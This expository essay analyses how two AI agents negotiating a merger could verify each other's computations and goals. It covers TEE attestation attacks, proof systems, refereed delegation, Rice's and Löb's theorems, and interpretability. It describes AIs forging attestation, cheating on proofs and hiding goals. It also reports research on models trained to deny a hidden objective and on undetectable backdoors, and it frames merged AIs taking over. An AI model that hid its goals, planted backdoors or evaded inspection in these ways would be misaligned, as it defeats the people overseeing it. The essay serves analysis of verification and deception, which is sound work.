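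Attestation is weakest when the agent under inspection owns the machine. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, describes two attacks from autumn 2025 on trusted execution environments (TEEs), the protected parts of such chips. In the first, WireTap, researchers used less than $1,000 of hardware to extract a signing key from an Intel system in under 45 minutes. They could then forge reports that Intel's own software accepted. The second, TEE.fail, cost about the same and worked on newer systems. SecurityWeek reports that it works by placing a device between the processor and the memory, and that the stolen keys also let an attacker run AI programs on Nvidia's chips without the protections those chips are supposed to provide. According to SC Media, neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a fix.

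Both attacks require physical access, which B has to every machine at its own site. B could extract a key from one of these machines and sign a false report about what it runs. The attacks are less of a threat to a joint agent built in a place that both agents guard, since neither can attach a device unobserved. Attestation can then confirm that nobody has changed the software since construction, but both agents still have to watch the construction itself.

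ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026), a research plan from a British government funding agency, compares this kind of hardware with cryptographic methods. The hardware is practical today but has weaker guarantees, so the plan recommends it for low-stakes interactions. For higher stakes, it recommends cryptography if the task is computationally light or the parties can tolerate a large overhead. A merger has the highest possible stakes, but it happens only once, so A and B can use methods that would be much too slow for everyday use.

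### Proofs that a weak verifier can check

Even if A's computers are too slow to repeat B's computation, A may still be able to check the answer, because checking an answer can take much less work than finding it. Suppose B multiplies two tables of numbers, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. The standard method takes a billion multiplications. In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds showed how to check the result using a random list of 1,000 zeros and ones. A multiplies B's answer by this list. A then multiplies the second original table by the list, multiplies the first table by the result, and checks whether the two final lists match. This takes about 3 million multiplications and catches a wrong answer at least half the time. If A repeats the test with 20 random lists, the chance of missing an error is less than one in a million.

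An interactive proof extends this idea to long computations. B encodes the computation as polynomials, and A asks for their values at random points. Two different polynomials of degree 100 agree at no more than 100 points. So if A picks one of a trillion points at random, a false polynomial has at most a one in ten billion chance of matching the true one. In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that a weak verifier can use such questions to check the answer to any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it takes an enormous amount of time. The proof is secure even if B cheats and has unlimited computing power, which matters because A may not know how powerful B is.

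A succinct proof lets B prove its result without answering questions from A. B typically seals a record of its computation with a cryptographic commitment, uses a hash of the sealed record to choose the random points at which the record is tested, and publishes one short proof that anybody can check. But B could forge a proof if it had enough computing power to break the cryptography. If A suspects that B does, it should use an interactive proof and choose the random points itself.

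The work of checking a computation grows very slowly with its length. *Improved Delegation of Computation using Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Chung, Kalai and Vadhan, 2010) describes a scheme in which, after some preparation, the verifier's time depends only on the logarithm of the number of steps. Multiplying the number of steps by a thousand adds only about 10 to its base-2 logarithm.

The prover has to do much more work. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, estimate that producing a succinct proof typically takes at least 1,000 times as much work as the computation itself. One system they cite needs around 15 minutes to prove that a language model with up to 13 billion parameters ran correctly on one input. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, put the figure at 10,000 times or more.

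If proving a computation takes 1,000 times as long as running it, an hour's computation takes six weeks to prove on the same hardware. At 10,000 times as long, it takes about 14 months. A and B might accept that delay for a single draw that decides who gets the universe, especially since B, the stronger agent, can do the proving, but they couldn't accept it for every decision the joint agent makes afterwards.

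More hardware can shorten the wait for a proof. *NanoZK* (2026) splits the proof for a language model into separate proofs for each layer, which many machines can produce at the same time. Each proof is only a few kilobytes.

Other researchers want to prove how a model was trained. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers models with up to 13 billion parameters, though it estimates the proving time by adding up measurements of separate operations. Dai suggests that merging agents look for each other's original goals in their training records, and such proofs might help with this. B could prove that it came from a particular training run without revealing the data, but A would still have to work out what goal that training produced.

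Anchuri and colleagues also propose a check that takes B milliseconds instead of minutes. B commits to the values of all the artificial neurons in its model. A picks a random neuron in the last layer and checks that its value follows from the values of the neurons that feed into it. A then picks one of those neurons at random and repeats the check, layer by layer, until it reaches the input. In the experiments, this test always caught a model that behaved very differently from the promised one, and the researchers' attempted forgeries also failed. But B might still escape detection with a better forgery, or with a model that differs from the agreed one only in rare cases.

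The researchers recommend their method for situations with many repeated queries or with penalties for cheating. A merger has neither if B needs to cheat only once and nobody can punish it afterwards. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) warns that monitoring and penalties are not enough when a few outcomes have extreme payoffs. It mentions incidents in which somebody exploited such an imbalance and caused a loss of $20 million.

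### Two rivals and a simple referee

If A and B have both done the same computation and disagree about the answer, a referee can find out who is wrong by checking a single step. Cryptographers call this refereed delegation.

Suppose the lottery depends on the small time-lock puzzle from earlier, which involves squaring 2 ten times modulo 77. An even result means paperclips and an odd one means staples. The true result is 16, but B claims it is 53.

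| Step | A's value | B's value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 16 | 16 |
| 7 | 25 | 26 |
| 8 | 9 | 60 |
| 9 | 4 | 58 |
| 10 | 16 | 53 |

The referee doesn't need to see this whole table. It asks both agents for their values at step 5, halfway through. The values match, so the error must come later. They match at step 6 but differ at step 7, so the error is in step 7. The referee squares 16 to get 256, divides by 77 and finds a remainder of 25, which shows that B has cheated.

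Each question halves the disputed part of the computation, so a dispute over 2^40 steps (about a trillion) narrows to a single step after 40 rounds. In a real computation, the state after each step may be very large, so the agents send hashes of it and reveal only the data needed to check the disputed step.

*Refereed delegation of computation* (2013) presents a working version for Windows programs, tested on commercial cloud servers. It also gives a one-round protocol for computations that divide well among many processors. That protocol is secure even if the cheat has unlimited computing power.

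Refereed delegation works if at least one side gives the true answer, and a lottery gives the real winner a strong reason to do so. If B falsely announces that staples have won, A loses everything unless it exposes the lie. If staples did win and A denies it, B has the same reason to expose A's lie. *Refereed Learning* (2025) applies the same principle to judging the quality of AI models that the judge can't see inside. The judge can do this much more accurately and with far fewer resources when it has help from two competing experts, one of whom is honest.

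The referee can also be simple enough for A to understand completely, however sophisticated B is. But A must be able to do the whole computation itself, even if slowly. If B takes a day and A takes 100 days, the joint agent must wait at least 100 days before it accepts B's answer. A can't challenge anything if it has already handed over all its computers. To avoid this, the joint agent could lend each agent a machine that is powerful enough for the computation but useless for a war.

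Arun and colleagues adapted the method to training AI models. Their referee finds the training step at which two accounts diverge, then the operation within that step. Carrying out that operation takes about a hundredth of the computation needed to run the model.

Rounding can make two honest agents get different results, which would lead the referee to conclude wrongly that one of them had cheated. Computers round their results, so adding the same three numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and different chips may use different orders. Arun and colleagues wrote software that makes different chips use the same order, with an overhead of around 60% when running or training a small Llama model.

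| Method | Cost | What A relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Succinct proof | At least 1,000 to 10,000 times the original computation | B can't break the cryptography |
| Refereed delegation | Less than 10 times the original computation, for all parties together | A can repeat the computation |
| Checking random paths through a network | Milliseconds for B | B can't forge a convincing record |

### Why no test works for every program

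All these methods can show that a program ran correctly, but A also needs to know whether the program will do what the two agents agreed. No test can tell A, for every program, whether that program will ever betray A. If A had such a test, it could find out whether any program P ever finishes. A would apply the test to an agent that serves A faithfully while running P in the background, and betrays A only if P finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine, for every program, whether it finishes.

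In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a much more general result, now called Rice's theorem. If a property concerns what a program does rather than how it is written, and some programs have it while others don't, then no method can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

But A only needs to find one program it can verify, so it can reject any it can't, including some that would have been safe. A program that just goes through a list of 100 items once will obviously finish, even though Turing proved that no test can determine this for every program. A and B can build the joint agent from parts like this and write a proof of its behaviour as they go.

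People have done this on a small scale. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a computer-checked proof that seL4, an operating system kernel of about 8,700 lines of code, behaves as specified. The project took about 20 person-years. The stronger of A and B could look for the proof, and the weaker could check it with a simple program.

A participant in the discussion under *How could AIs see each other's source code?* made a similar point about airports. Security officers can do their job without being cleverer than every smuggler if they make smuggling difficult enough that most travellers leave their contraband at home. Likewise, A can insist on a design that is easy to inspect and refuse to merge if B won't provide one. Another participant objected that officers know roughly what to look for and can survive a mistake, while A may not know what a more intelligent agent could hide, and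 one mistake could destroy A.

A proof also depends on a correct description of what the program should do. "Returns the larger of two numbers" is fairly easy to define, but "makes paperclips" is much harder to define in terms of what a machine's cameras show. If the definition is slightly wrong, the joint agent may satisfy it and still produce something that A doesn't want. Sun and colleagues point out a related weakness in commitments: even a completely binding one can fail if the information fed into it is false.

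### Trusting the joint agent's reasoning

The joint agent may later redesign itself, so A can't check all the code that will ever run. A could instead demand that the joint agent prove that a change is safe before making it. Before accepting this arrangement, A would like to prove that whenever the joint agent proves a change safe, the change really is safe.

Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, makes it difficult for A to verify the joint agent's reasoning. Suppose A and the joint agent reason from the same axioms. Then these axioms can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true" only for statements they can already prove. So A can't show in advance that all the joint agent's safety proofs will be right. It can show this only for changes that it could prove safe directly, but the point of building a more capable agent was that A wouldn't have to do all that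 agent's thinking.

A can vouch for an agent that uses weaker axioms than its own. But that agent could only vouch for a successor with even weaker axioms, so the reasoning would get weaker with each generation. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in a 2013 paper on AIs that modify themselves.

The problem is serious for an agent that acts only on proofs, but less so for one that can act on strong evidence. Mathematicians trust their usual axioms without a proof that everything those axioms imply is true. A already relies on its own axioms whenever it makes a decision, so trusting another agent that uses the same ones adds little risk. A can also check the joint agent's decision rule. For example, it might prove that the rule always compares options by the agreed weighted sum, without having to endorse every conclusion the joint agent will reach.

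### Goals inside a neural network

Dai brought up joint construction in reply to Ngo, who objected that it helps only if the source code contains an explicit utility function. If the code is a neural network that nobody can interpret, A and B can watch every step of the machine's construction and still not know what goals it will pursue.

This objection applies at two stages. While A and B are bargaining, neither can detect a misreported goal by inspecting the other's code. Later, if they can only make a capable joint agent by training a neural network, they can agree on the data and the training method and still be unsure what goal the trained network will have.

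Dai had answered a similar objection in 2019. He thought each AI could isolate the part of its network that scores outcomes, instead of writing its goals out as a formula, and the joint agent could then maximise a weighted average of the two scores. A and B would still need to look inside these parts to bargain over the weights, since scores from two networks have no common scale. An AI's goal might also be too entangled with the rest of its network to isolate. Dai expected AIs like this to lose out to slightly less intelligent ones that could merge because their goals were separable.

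Ngo at first doubted that agents with explicit goals would be competitive, just as AI systems built from hand-written rules have lost out to neural networks. He then considered companies, which can raise money and merge more easily because they come fairly close to having a simple goal, maximising shareholder value. Royal marriages once united countries, such as those that became Spain, because a royal family's interests were much simpler than a whole people's. Ngo concluded that whether agents can merge depends more on whether others can understand their goals than on whether they maximise expected utility.

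Dai worried that if agents with simple goals can merge and take over, others may feel pressure to simplify their own goals before they understand what they want. Ngo was more hopeful, partly because most agents don't want their goals simplified and so have a reason to cooperate to reduce that pressure.

If the goal is separate from the rest of the agent, A may be able to verify the part that scores outcomes, but it also has to know that the rest of the network acts on those scores. A planner that B trained could ignore the scores, or find a plan that scores well and secretly favours staples.

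Another reply to Ngo was that AIs could agree to reveal their inner workings to each other, but they might not understand what they saw. In *How could AIs see each other's source code?*, a sceptic argued that there may be no shortcut to understanding another mind, so A might have to simulate B in full, which would take more computing power than B has. Another participant replied that B could compress itself into a program that runs on a single processor in a sealed box, where A can examine it, and that A should refuse to deal with B if it won't do this. The discussion left open what the compressed version of B would reveal about the full one.

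### What current tools can certify

Interpretability researchers study the inner workings of neural networks. Their tools can sometimes find a hidden goal, but can't prove that a network doesn't have one.

Asking a network about its goals isn't enough to reveal them. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* describes a model that its developers trained to use the word "incidentally" whenever it answered a physics question. When another AI questioned it, the model convincingly denied having this goal and admitted it only when given a password. If a model always denies its goal, an investigator who sees only its answers may have no evidence of it.

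Access to a model's internals and history makes a hidden objective much easier to find. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. This is encouraging for A, since B would have to give A the same access in a merger. But the teams knew there was something to find, and the model wasn't more intelligent than they were. B could study every available tool and design a network that passes A's checks.

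A stronger agent may also have goals that no practical inspection can find. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed how someone who trains a model can plant a back door in it, so that the model behaves normally until it receives a secret signal. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody with realistic computing power can find the back door by testing the model's behaviour or, for one simple kind of network, even by examining the network's internals and training data.

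The trainer can hide a back door in that kind of network by tampering only with the random numbers used in training and doing everything else honestly. A proof that B had followed the agreed training procedure would therefore not catch it, unless the proof also covered where the random numbers came from. A and B can prevent this attack by producing the random numbers together, the same way they draw lots. Even then, neither could be sure that the training data was harmless, or that the other didn't know of a different kind of back door.
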